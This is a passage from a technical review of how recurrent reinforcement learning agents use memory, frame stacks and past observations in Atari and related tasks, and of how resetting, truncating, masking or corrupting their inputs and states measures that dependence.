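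Longer training takes a lot of computation, however. In Hausknecht and Stone's measurements, the backward pass that computes a training update took 13.6 milliseconds for a feedforward network with four frames and 77.3 milliseconds, almost six times as long, for an LSTM with one frame and ten-step sequences. When computation is limited, the feedforward network with stacked frames can be the better choice even if both agents would eventually reach the same score.

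The length of those sequences, called the truncation length, is another possible factor. During training, the algorithm traces each error back through a limited number of earlier steps, so it cannot reliably learn connections that span more steps than that. In *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks*, Javed, Shah and colleagues (2023) tested this with LSTMs on Atari. They removed frame stacking and frame skipping and shrank the screen to 16 by 16 pixels, so small that the ball in Pong is often invisible in a single frame. With eight LSTM units, the error fell as they raised the truncation length from 2 to 15.

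Network size also affected the error. With a truncation length of eight, an LSTM with two units had twice the error of one with 15 units. Longer sequences and larger networks both require more computation, so the researchers also compared settings that used roughly equal amounts. A truncation length of five with seven units performed best, ahead of a length of 15 with two units.

These networks predicted the discounted return from recordings of trained agents and did not play the games, so a lower error does not imply a higher score. The results show that truncation can limit what an LSTM learns from Atari frames, but they do not explain why a single-frame agent would fail to detect simple motion, since that requires only two successive frames.

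The effect of removing frame stacking can depend heavily on the game. In *Simple, Good, Fast*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) trained an agent that had no recurrent state and learned inside its own model of the game. Without frame stacking, its score dropped in all five games they tested. It failed completely in Boxing and Breakout but lost little in Kung Fu Master, possibly because the enemies there face the way they are moving, so one frame is enough to tell their direction. If the effect also varies by game for recurrent agents, a study's conclusion about frame stacking will depend partly on which games it includes.

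Recurrent agents are sensitive to design details. In Hausknecht and Stone's tests on Beam Rider, replacing the first fully connected layer with an LSTM gave an improvement of 709 per cent, compared with 418 per cent for placing the LSTM after that layer. CleanRL's *LSTM no framestack*, a report on an attempt to match another PPO implementation, lists differences that are easy to overlook. CleanRL's version had 512 LSTM units, while the original had 128, and it had mistakenly connected the LSTM to the policy but not to the value estimate.

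Researchers often choose settings that suit the agent without memory. SB3 Contrib's *PPO vs RecurrentPPO (aka PPO LSTM) on environments with masked velocity* compares the two on simple control tasks that hide velocity. PPO with stacked observations was usually at least as good as recurrent PPO, and faster. But the developers had tuned the settings for ordinary PPO, and they warn that these settings are probably not the best for recurrent PPO.

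### Adding history beyond the frame stack

*Decision Transformer* (2021) reports a result that seems to show that a longer history helps in Atari, although few of the games seem to require more than four frames. The agent is a Transformer trained only on recorded play. It receives the last $K$ steps, each with a frame stack, an action and the return still to come, and learns to predict the recorded action. The table compares the usual context of 30 steps (50 in Pong) with a context of one step. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional player.

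| Game | Long context | One step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 73.9 ± 10 |
| Q*bert | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 13.6 ± 11.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |

The longer context made a large difference in Breakout and an even larger one in Pong. In Q*bert, the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. Seaquest scores were close to random play with either context length.

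The paper suggests that the context may help the network identify which policy produced the recorded actions. This is plausible because the recordings span a DQN agent's whole training, so they include both unskilled and skilled play. Earlier steps therefore provide evidence about the policy as well as the game. The test removes past actions and returns along with past frames, so it cannot show that the older frames caused the difference in performance.

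Each training example is a sequence of $K$ steps, and the network learns from every action in it. With $K = 1$, each update would also use far fewer actions unless the researchers used more sequences.

Later tests on simulated robots found much smaller effects. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), extending the context from 10 to 50 steps changed scores by less than about two points in three tasks. Going from 32 to 1,024 steps raised the score in one task from 86.3 to 91.4 and left the other two almost unchanged. These results do not conflict with the Atari ones, because none of these agents had a context of one step, and a short history may provide most of the benefit.

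### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that the frame stack matters for Atari agents without memory. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) retrained DQN on five games with different frame stacks and frame skips, using five runs per setting. Both choices had large effects on the score. Castro takes this as evidence that a single Atari screen is only a partial observation of the game. That is a reasonable conclusion about one frame, but extra frames could also help by making learning easier. Neither Castro nor Robine and colleagues varied the stack of a recurrent agent, so their results cannot settle the disagreement.

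Outside Atari, *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) shows how strongly such comparisons depend on the training set-up. It trained feedforward networks to control a simulated humanoid robot. A stack of eight observations gave a return of 99.1, compared with 77.9 for a single observation. A stack of 16 did worse than eight and varied widely between runs. An earlier study had reported only about 30 for a single observation, so the change in training set-up raised the return more than twice as much as the extra history did.

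*Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2025) supports the idea that reward is a poor training signal for memory. In the study, an LSTM first learned to compress and reconstruct the search path without rewards. Agents with this pretrained memory outperformed both agents with an ordinary LSTM and agents with stacked inputs. Shi and colleagues' second explanation predicts this pattern, although a search path is much simpler than a sequence of Atari screens.

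Researchers still combine stacks with recurrence. The network in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) receives the last four frames of a pattern of moving dots and passes them to an LSTM, which can accumulate evidence over a longer period. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), agents choose a memory action as well as an ordinary one, so they can learn which observations to keep in the stack instead of always keeping the latest. With an LSTM, this method takes two passes through the network for each decision.

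### When a recurrent agent needs a frame stack

Recurrent agents do not always need frame stacking. Single-frame LSTM agents have matched DQN on average across nine games and learned to play Pong perfectly. Shi and colleagues' result supports only the narrower conclusion that their GRU agents learned better with a stack under their training conditions. Stacking is most likely to help when training is short, rewards provide little information about what to store, or the settings were tuned for a feedforward agent.

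To test this explanation, researchers could train GRU and LSTM agents with one frame and with four on the same games, well past the point where the four-frame agents stop improving. They could also give half of the agents an extra task, such as predicting the next frame. If the gap between one-frame and four-frame agents closed with longer training or the extra task, the four-frame stack would be a shortcut for learning. If the gap remained but shrank with larger recurrent states, that would greatly strengthen Shi and colleagues' first explanation, that the GRU loses information.

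## Resetting, shortening and corrupting the recurrent state

A recurrent agent computes its new state from its current input and its previous state:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

Masking part of the frame stack changes $x_t$ but leaves intact $h_{t-1}$ and everything the network has stored from earlier frames. The masking experiment of Shi and colleagues therefore could not show whether their agent's GRU made up for the hidden frames. To find out, an experimenter has to alter the recurrent state, or alter an old observation and track its effect over later time steps.

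### Three ways to reach the state

The simplest intervention is to set the recurrent state to zero. Resetting it once in the middle of a game shows how much the agent's performance drops and how quickly it recovers, since the agent starts rebuilding the state at the next step. Resetting it at every step leaves the agent with only its current input, which for most Atari agents still contains four frames.

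An experimenter can also shorten the memory by rebuilding the state from the last $k$ inputs. Before each action, the network starts from zero, processes those inputs in order and uses the state it ends with:

$$h^{(k)}_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h^{(k)}_{s} = f\big(x_s, h^{(k)}_{s-1}\big) \quad \text{for } s = t-k+1, \dots, t.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the same as clearing the state at every step. Repeating the test with larger values of $k$ gives a curve of return against history length, and the point where the curve levels off indicates how much history the agent needs. If each input is a four-frame stack, $k$ inputs cover $k + 3$ frames.

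Resetting and shortening both remove all information from observations before a certain point. The experimenter can trace the effect of a single frame by corrupting that observation, leaving the others unchanged, and comparing the agent's later outputs with the original ones.

Clearing the state has a drawback similar to that of a blank frame. Zero is a particular state, which the agent normally has only at the start of a game, so it may play as if the game had just begun. Rebuilding the state does not fully solve this. Suppose that one entry of a GRU has an update gate of 0.01 and that every frame gives it the same candidate value $c$. After $k$ steps from zero, the entry is

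$$\big(1 - 0.99^k\big)\,c,$$

which is 8 per cent of $c$ after eight steps and only half of it after 69. Every frame contained the necessary information, but the entry is still far smaller than in normal play, and the rest of the network may respond badly to it. A lower return may therefore come from an unfamiliar state as well as from lost information. How unfamiliar a zero state is depends on how the agent was trained.

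### How R2D2 starts from the middle of a game

R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) combines a four-frame stack with an LSTM. Kapturowski and colleagues report that it was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. Many copies of the agent play at once and store short sequences of play, which a separate learner samples to train the network. Most of these sequences begin mid-game, so the learner needs a starting recurrent state for each one.

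The usual choice was to start the recurrent state at zero, as Hausknecht and Stone did. This is simple, but it makes the network estimate values without the memory it would have had at that point in the game. An agent trained this way may learn to rely less on its memory.

The alternative is to save the recurrent state during play and start training from it. The saved state keeps information from before the sequence began, but the learner has usually changed the network since the state was saved, and the new network may represent the same situation differently. Kapturowski and colleagues call this change representational drift and the resulting mismatch recurrent state staleness.

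With burn-in, the learner runs the current network over the first part of a sequence only to produce a better starting state, and then trains on the rest. R2D2 uses stored states together with a burn-in of 40 steps.

To compare these methods, they measured how much the choice of start state changes the network's estimates. Let $h_{t+i}$ be the state that the agent stored during play and $\hat h_{t+i}$ the state that the learner computes for the same step. If $q(h; \hat\theta)$ is the list of action values that the current network, with parameters $\hat\theta$, calculates from state $h$, the Q-value discrepancy is

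$$\Delta Q = \frac{\big\|q(\hat h_{t+i}; \hat\theta) - q(h_{t+i}; \hat\theta)\big\|_2}{\big|\max_{a,j}\, q(\hat h_{t+j}; \hat\theta)_a\big|}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the two lists. The denominator is the size of the largest value in the sequence, which makes results comparable across tasks with different scores. For example, if the learner's state gives values of 10 and 8 for two actions and the stored state gives 9.7 and 7.6, the distance is 0.5. If 10 is the largest value in the sequence, the discrepancy is 0.05.

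The researchers measured this in DMLab, a set of first-person 3D tasks, many of which require memory. Zero start states gave the largest discrepancies. These shrank towards the end of a sequence, as the network took in more frames, but remained larger than with stored states. Burn-in helped mainly at the start of the sequence, and combining burn-in with stored states gave the smallest discrepancies at the end.

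These results concern training in DMLab, so they do not show how much an Atari agent uses its memory. Even in Atari, the discrepancy would not measure memory use directly, because it could be small either when the learner has recovered the right state or when the state hardly affects the values. In the example above, the discrepancy is 0.05 and the best action is the same under both states. The stored state is also an imperfect reference because an older version of the network produced it.

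### Shortening R2D2's memory in Ms. Pac-Man

Kapturowski and colleagues also tested how much trained agents rely on their memory. They used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where four frames show nearly everything that matters, and a DMLab water maze task that requires memory. On each task they trained one agent with zero start states and another with stored states. They then rebuilt each agent's state from its last $k$ inputs during play, reduced $k$ step by step, and averaged the score over ten episodes.

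In both tasks, the scores fell gradually as the history became shorter. The agents' highest action values also moved further from those of the unrestricted agent, and their preferred actions matched its preferred actions less often. This is direct evidence that an Atari agent's actions and returns depended on its history even though it already had a four-frame stack.

In Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained with stored states and agents trained with zero start states performed similarly with their full history, but the score of the agent trained with stored states fell much faster when its history was shortened. Kapturowski and colleagues conclude that zero start states limit how well an agent learns to use its memory. In the water maze, where memory matters more, the agent trained with stored states also scored higher with its full history.

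The faster fall could also be due to unfamiliar states. An agent trained with zero start states has practised recovering from a zero state in the middle of a game thousands of times, while the other agent has done so only at the start of a game. The rebuilt states are therefore less familiar to the other agent, and its score could fall faster even if both agents had stored the same amount of useful information. Ten episodes is also a small sample for a game with scores as variable as Ms. Pac-Man's.

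The drop also does not show that the game requires a longer memory, because an agent that learned to play with an LSTM may rely on it for information it could have taken from the frame stack. Kapturowski and colleagues trained a version of R2D2 without an LSTM, and it learned more slowly and reached lower scores. But removing the LSTM changes the network's architecture as well as its access to past observations.

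The trained River Raid agents of Duarte and colleagues played almost as well after losing their memory, so the result for Ms. Pac-Man may not apply to other games or agents.

### Finding the history length an agent needs

More recent truncation tests use tasks where the necessary history is known or easier to control. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt their trained agents' states from the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 observations. In the Copy-$k$ task, the agent must report the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago, so it needs $k + 1$ observations, including the current one. The return rose sharply at about that length, which is good evidence that the test can detect a memory requirement.

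In ordinary CartPole, returns levelled off with short histories. With the positions hidden, the agent had to infer them from other observations and needed a longer history to recover its return. Limiting the history therefore affected the two tasks differently, as it should if it measures useful memory.

The history length at which the return levels off applies only to the trained agent being tested. One agent may need 16 observations because it learned to average over many noisy ones, while another could manage with four. The shortest histories may also lower the return simply because they are unfamiliar to the agent, as probably happened with LEM and LinOSS.

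### Swapping one state for another

One way to avoid an unfamiliar state is to replace the agent's state with a real one from another episode. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot controller in *MemJev*. Their model chooses the next subgoal, such as lifting a particular cup, and a separate policy carries it out. The model receives the last eight frames directly and has a recurrent state for everything older, similar to an Atari agent with a frame stack and an LSTM.

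Three tests altered the recurrent state without retraining the model. The first rebuilt the state before every decision from the last eight frames. The second stopped adding new frames to it after an initial video demonstration. The third swapped it for the state from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task. A fourth test used a newly trained model with no recurrent memory. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in 16 simulated tasks, which fall into four groups.

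| Recurrent state | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Rebuilt from eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen after demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| New model without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

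Rebuilding the state lowered performance by 30.5 percentage points, while the new model without memory was 19.1 points worse than the original, so about a third of the loss was avoidable with the same eight frames. The original model may have handled the rebuilt states badly, or it may have relied on memory for information that the new model learned to extract from recent frames. In the counting tasks, retraining recovered half of the loss.

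Freezing the state removed the record of the robot's own progress but kept the demonstration. Success collapsed in the counting tasks but hardly changed in the imitation tasks, a difference that a general disruption of the model would not easily explain.

In the counting tasks, swapping in the state from the corresponding point of another episode did much less damage than rebuilding the state, probably because the other episode had often reached a similar count. In the reference tasks, which depend on details such as the order of the demonstrated placements, swapping was almost as harmful as rebuilding. The swapped state was normal, but its details were wrong for the current episode.

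A swapped state gives the agent false information instead of none, so it can do more harm than forgetting. It would still be a useful control for the Ms. Pac-Man result. If R2D2 lost few points with a state from another game but many with a zero state, much of the zero-state loss would be because that state is unfamiliar to the agent.

Park and colleagues also tracked how the model's decisions changed over time. For the first 6.4 seconds after the demonstration ended, its last frames were still among the eight that the model could access directly, and the unaltered model chose the correct subgoal at least 94 per cent of the time. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the demonstration, the unaltered model was correct 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent with the frozen state and 30.6 per cent with the rebuilt one. Unlike a single average score, accuracy measured over time separates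 the contribution of the recent frames from that of the recurrent state.

### Old observations that should not matter

Resetting a state shows whether its contents affect performance, but not which observations they came from. Wang and colleagues traced the influence of individual observations in POPGym Arcade, their set of ten Atari-like games. Each game has a fully observable and a partially observable version, with the same rules, actions and image size. In the fully observable Breakout, the ball has a tail that shows its speed and direction. The partially observable version removes the tail and hides the ball while it moves downwards. The partially observable Skittles, a game of dodging falling blocks, hides each block with probability 0.5 at every step, much like Flickering Pong.

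In the fully observable versions, a perfect value estimate would not depend on earlier screens, so unnecessary memory is easy to recognise. The researchers also gave their networks a connection that bypasses the memory, so an agent could easily ignore the past.

By passing gradients backwards through the memory, they calculated how sensitive the agent's value estimates at step $n$ were to the pixels of each screen $o_t$. The share of the total sensitivity that belongs to $o_t$ is

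$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_{a} \big\|\nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat s_n, a)\big\|_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_{a} \big\|\nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat s_n, a)\big\|_1},$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the output of the memory at step $n$ and the sums over $a$ include every action. The norm adds up the absolute gradients of all the pixels. Suppose that the current screen has a total gradient of 6 and four earlier screens have 1 each. The current screen's share is then 0.6, and the past accounts for the other 0.4.

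Episodes differ in length, so Wang and colleagues rescale time to run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and average the shares over many episodes. They call the result the recall density. In every fully observable game, the first two thirds of the episode contributed substantially. They call this effect "value smearing" because the agents attribute value to screens that are irrelevant to it.

Several checks make it unlikely that this effect was an accident of one training method. The agents whose gradients the researchers examined most closely had stopped improving, and their results varied little between runs. The effect also appeared with DQN and in PPO's action probabilities. It remained when the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that the network only had to predict the next reward. The difficulty of estimating long-term returns therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

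Recall density can overstate how much an agent depends on the past. It measures shares of the total influence, so many negligible effects can add up to a large share. If each of 200 old screens had a gradient 200 times smaller than the current screen's, the past would account for half of the total. The gradient also measures sensitivity to changes that never occur in the game, such as a slight change in the colour of a wall. A network can be sensitive to such a change in an old screen even if its actions don't vary with the past in normal play.

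### Following a corrupted frame forward

The replay tests of Wang and colleagues show that past frames can change an agent's decisions. In CartPole, noise in a single frame could change which action had the highest value 50 or even 100 steps later.

The agent in this test used a linear recurrent unit (LRU), and its design helps to explain how an error can last so long. A layer of this kind updates its state by

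$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed after training. If the experimenter replaces $x_s$ with $x_s'$, the difference in the layer's state $k$ steps later is

$$h'_{s+k} - h_{s+k} = A^k B\,(x_s' - x_s).$$

Later inputs do not appear in this expression, so they cannot make the error decay faster. If an entry keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step, 61 per cent of the error remains after 50 steps and 37 per cent after 100. If it keeps 90 per cent, about half a per cent remains after 50 steps.

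A GRU can adjust its gates to overwrite an error, but it won't necessarily do so. Wang and colleagues found that a noisy frame early in an episode changed the later action probabilities of a GRU agent trained with PPO.

Shuffling the first few observations also changed the later outputs of agents with an LRU in BattleShip and MineSweeper. It had the same effect on agents with a Transformer in CartPole, although a Transformer has no recurrent state. This test rules out the convolutional layers as the cause, so unusual histories can disturb an agent even when every frame is familiar.

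These tests show that one frame can have a long-lasting effect, but the published examples do not show how often that effect changes an action. The tests replay fixed recordings, so they also do not measure the effect on the return.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only model-free agents, which learn a policy or value estimates directly without a model of the game, and they do not know whether agents that learn to predict the next screen would behave the same way. In the partially observable games, they found similar effects but could not separate the useful influence of old screens from the useless influence. They also say it is difficult to prove that value smearing causes the lower scores of agents with memory.

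The POPGym Arcade games are similar in style to Atari games, but they have random starting positions and random events, and the agents receive one screen at a time. In an Atari agent with a four-frame stack, a corrupted frame would enter the network four times, but the three other frames in each input might help the agent recover. The POPGym Arcade results alone don't show which effect would be stronger.

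### When forgetting would help

An agent can depend on the past in ways that lower its return. Wang and colleagues found that when the current screen showed everything the agent needed, every memory design they tried did worse on average across their games than a network without memory, though results varied a great deal between games. The table gives average returns for three memory designs and the memoryless network, first on the fully observable version and then on the partially observable one.

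| Game and difficulty | No memory | LRU | Simplified GRU | Gated Delta Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout, easy | 0.86 / −0.01 | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.75 / −0.27 | 0.67 / −0.12 |
| BattleShip, hard | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| NoisyPole, hard | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Tetris, easy | −0.23 / −0.23 | −0.99 / −0.99 | −0.99 / −0.99 | −0.99 / −0.99 |

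In the partially observable Breakout, the LRU clearly outperformed the network without memory, while the simplified GRU scored below it. Adding memory can therefore lower an agent's score even when the agent needs information from the past. In both versions of Tetris, all three memory designs did far worse than the memoryless network.

NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random disturbances, shows the opposite effect, with memory raising the return even when the current screen was supposed to be sufficient. The agents may have learned to average out errors in reading the screen, or the additional parameters may have helped. The BattleShip result is more surprising, because the LRU agents scored higher when most of the board was hidden. Having less information on the screen may have made the game easier to learn.

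Because these scores come from separately trained agents, they do not show that removing a trained agent's old observations would improve its play, though they make it plausible. The closest direct evidence comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, whose GRU agent did best in CartPole without its history.

An unchanged return after a reset is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an agent's memory adds 30 points to its score in some situations and subtracts 30 in others. Clearing the state removes both effects, so the average score stays the same even though many actions change. Kapturowski and colleagues avoided part of this problem in Ms. Pac-Man by recording both the score and how often the agent's preferred action changed. Comparing these two measures in individual situations would also show where the memory helps or harms performance.

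## What a drop in score does and does not show

A fall in score can mislead as well. When researchers blank a frame or clear a recurrent state and the score goes down, they usually reason like this:

- The intervention removed information about the past.
- It changed nothing else that affects the agent.
- The agent's expected return fell.
- So the agent was using that information to earn its return.

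The argument that an agent depends on past observations because its score drops without them is valid, but every premise is open to doubt. A mask can disrupt the network as well as remove information from its input. Clearing a recurrent state may remove something other than information about past scenes, and an average over a few games can fall by chance. The reverse argument, that a frame is useless because the score did not drop without it, fails whenever another frame contains the same information.

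### When the mask itself does the damage

An unfamiliar input can sharply lower an image classifier's accuracy even when most of the useful information remains. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested ResNet-50, a standard network that correctly labelled 76.68 per cent of test photographs from the ImageNet collection. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information, although the usual reading of the first result would be that the missing pixels contained nearly all of it. About 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost seem to have come from its inability to handle such pictures.

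Blanking part of one Atari frame is much milder, but Atari agents are fragile too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues edited the console's working memory during play, mostly to make games easier. In their version of Freeway, for example, the cars stand still while the chicken crosses the road. They tested people and agents on 15 altered games after both had learned the originals. People improved clearly on 13 of them. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, still lost more than half of its performance on 10.

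These drops in score cannot come from missing information or a harder task, but they can still show what an agent relied on. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents had learned to use the paddle's position to work out where the ball was. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the paddle's position became misleading. The altered game was unfamiliar to the agents, but it also showed that they depended on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

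Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a good reply to the worry about unfamiliar inputs. They argue that if replacing part of a single trained network's input changes its output, the replacement clearly caused the change. A network trained to be familiar with such inputs might respond differently, but it would be a different network. So if masking slots 3 and 4 lowers an Atari agent's score, that agent's return does depend on what is in those slots.

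This reply is enough to establish return dependence under a particular mask, but it doesn't show that the agent used the hidden motion. Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned from its data, but the network's response to a kind of input absent from training depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A researcher tries to explain a judgement by replacing the word with a mask symbol and comparing the outputs, but that symbol never appeared in the training examples.

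Two Atari agents trained from different random seeds could play equally well but respond quite differently to a black rectangle in slot 3. Wide variation in a mask's effect between such agents would be a warning sign, although the agents might also have learned to use different frames.

Some masks also look more like the agent's training inputs than others. In set-ups that fill missing frames with zeros at the start of a game, the agent regularly sees stacks whose three older frames are blank, but never one whose newest frame is blank. If Shi and colleagues' agent trained this way, scheme "123" was more familiar to it than "234", which could help to explain why it coped with "123" but nearly failed under "234". The resemblance is only partial, because their masks covered part of each frame rather than all of it.

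*Exploratory Not Explanatory* uses "distortion" for a change to the pixels that leaves the state of the game unchanged. A distortion can therefore produce a picture that the game would never draw. The paper calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes other relevant things along with its target. Masking the newest frame has a similar fault, because it both hides motion and delays the agent's view.

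### Realistic frames, masked training and retraining

One remedy is to replace the hidden frames with ones the game could have drawn. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can move an object and have the game draw the result. In Breakout, Toybox could redraw the older frames so that the ball arrives from the left instead of the right, with the newest frame unchanged. The whole sequence would be possible in the game, so a change in the agent's action would have to come from the changed history. With a recurrent agent, the experimenter would also have to run the invented frames through the network, because its recurrent state would otherwise still reflect the real ones.

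This gives the agent false information instead of none, so it is better for showing that the past affects an action than for measuring how much the past helps. Networks can also handle plausible replacements poorly. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of text classifiers. One method filled the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaged the predictions, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. The two best methods were a mask symbol and a setting that made the network ignore the missing words. The mask symbol probably did well because the classifiers were built on language models originally trained with it, so this ranking may not apply to Atari frames.

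A second remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that they become familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of the words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

The words also looked less important when models had been trained with missing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in its answer. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models but by only 31.6 in the models trained this way, so more than two fifths of the apparent effect disappeared.

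Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, tried masked training on three Atari games. They trained a Transformer on recorded play while hiding frames at random, at a rate that rose to 80 per cent in Breakout and Seaquest. In place of a missing frame, the network received the last available one and the number of steps since it had arrived. This number let the network distinguish a missing frame from a scene in which nothing moved. The agent outperformed an ordinary Decision Transformer and two other methods when frames were missing.

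In some of the games, the agent trained with masked frames also did better than the ordinary Decision Transformer when no frames were missing, so masked training had changed how it played. An agent that often loses frames benefits from storing information that an ordinary agent could leave in its frame stack. Its dependence on the past may therefore result from the masked training. Masked training can also fail. When Hu and colleagues hid half of the frames while training a different kind of agent on simulated robots, the agent became slightly more robust in two tasks, but its performance collapsed in the third.

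The third remedy is to retrain without the missing input, as Hooker and colleagues did. They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain, but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original network too. This inference is weaker for Atari agents, which collect their own training data. An agent without older frames may learn a different style of play and rarely reach the situations in which the original agent needed them. Retraining also leaves some problems with the replacement value. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several later studies that found pitfalls in filling the gaps with a constant.

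Realistic frames are the best of these options for studying an existing agent, because they don't require changing it. Researchers who can choose which agent to study could use masked training from the start, as long as they limit their conclusions to agents trained that way.

### When one frame can replace another

Even a perfect mask can give the wrong answer if it hides one frame at a time. Suppose that an agent needs the newest frame, frame 4, and any one older frame from which to work out motion. Its return is

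$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } S \text{ contains frame 4 and at least one of frames 1, 2 and 3,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the set of visible frames. Masking frame 1, 2 or 3 alone costs nothing, and so does masking any two of them. Masking all three costs the full 100 points. An experimenter who tested only single frames would conclude that the agent doesn't use the past, when it cannot score a point without it.

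Shapley values avoid this mistake. Frame 4 adds 100 points unless it is the first frame revealed, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its value is 75. Frame 1 adds 100 points only if frame 4 comes first and frame 1 second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot 100 \approx 8.3.$$

Frames 2 and 3 have the same value, and the four values add up to 100.

But Shapley values do not show whether the older frames are interchangeable. A second agent that earns 75 points from frame 4 and a separate 8.3 from each older frame would have the same Shapley values but respond quite differently to masks.

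| Masked frames | Return if older frames are interchangeable | Return if each frame adds separately |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 91.7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 75 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |

Researchers should therefore report the return for every combination as well as the Shapley values.

Shi and colleagues' agent still performed well under scheme "123", unlike the first agent in the table. Their results fit the second agent better, whose frames contribute separately. But their agent also had a GRU, which might have supplied the motion information. Suppose that frame 4 is enough when combined with either an older frame or the recurrent state. Masking all three older frames would not lower the return, and neither would clearing the recurrent state while the stack is intact, but doing both would reduce the return to zero. With the recurrent state counted as a fifth source of information,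 the Shapley values are 80 for frame 4 and 5 for each of the others.

A mask can also lower the score by making the remaining observations misleading. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a taxi that has to collect a passenger before driving to the destination. If the taxi observes the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to set off for the destination too early, and it does worse than it would without knowing the destination. An Atari agent that loses one frame might similarly misread the others, so the lost points don't measure only the value of the hidden frame.

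### Memory as a clock

Even when a recurrent state clearly matters, it may not contain past scenes. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, examined an LSTM agent that outperformed an agent without memory by 25 percentage points. The task was to pick up a red ball on a 7-by-7 grid with walls and a green key as a distraction. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 area in front of it, so the ball was often out of sight and remembering the room seemed useful.

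But the LSTM was about four times larger than the other network, and it could also count steps. This mattered because episodes stopped after 32 steps, and success at step $t$ earned a reward of

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{32}.$$

Reveron-Fonseca separated these advantages by training agents of different sizes, with and without the current step as an extra input. One LSTM had its state erased at every step. The table shows each agent's success rate on 64 unseen maps, averaged over 10 or 20 training seeds.

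| Agent | Without clock (%) | With clock (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 95.0 | – |
| LSTM with its state erased | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| Wide network without memory | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| Small network without memory | 61.9 | 90.7 |
| Network with four stacked observations | – | 74.2 |

Erasing the state lowered the score by 28 points. By the usual argument, that drop would measure the value of remembering past observations, but supplying only a clock, the current step number, restored 24 of those points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 78 per cent of the difference between the small network and the LSTM to the clock, 9 per cent to the wider network and 13 per cent to whatever else the LSTM does.

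A linear model could predict the step number from the trained LSTM's state with an $R^2$ of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Before training, the $R^2$ was already 0.52, because a recurrent state drifts as it takes in observations. The current observation alone gave no useful prediction.

Reveron-Fonseca's explanation is that the same view is worth less late in an episode than early on. An agent that cannot tell the time has to average the two values, which makes its training signal worse. The clock may also have helped with the search, since an agent that keeps returning to the same view could turn left early in the episode and right later. A test with a reward that doesn't depend on time would help separate these possibilities, but the study did not include one.

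The study erased one LSTM's state during training as well as testing, so the 28-point gap shows how much worse an agent learned without memory. It does not show how much the successful LSTM would have lost if its state had been cleared only after training. The study also did not include an LSTM with both an intact state and a clock. Comparing that agent with the erased LSTM that had a clock would have shown more directly how much remembering the scene helped. Reveron-Fonseca planned a fully observable version of the task, the control that POPGym Arcade provides for its games, but did not run it.

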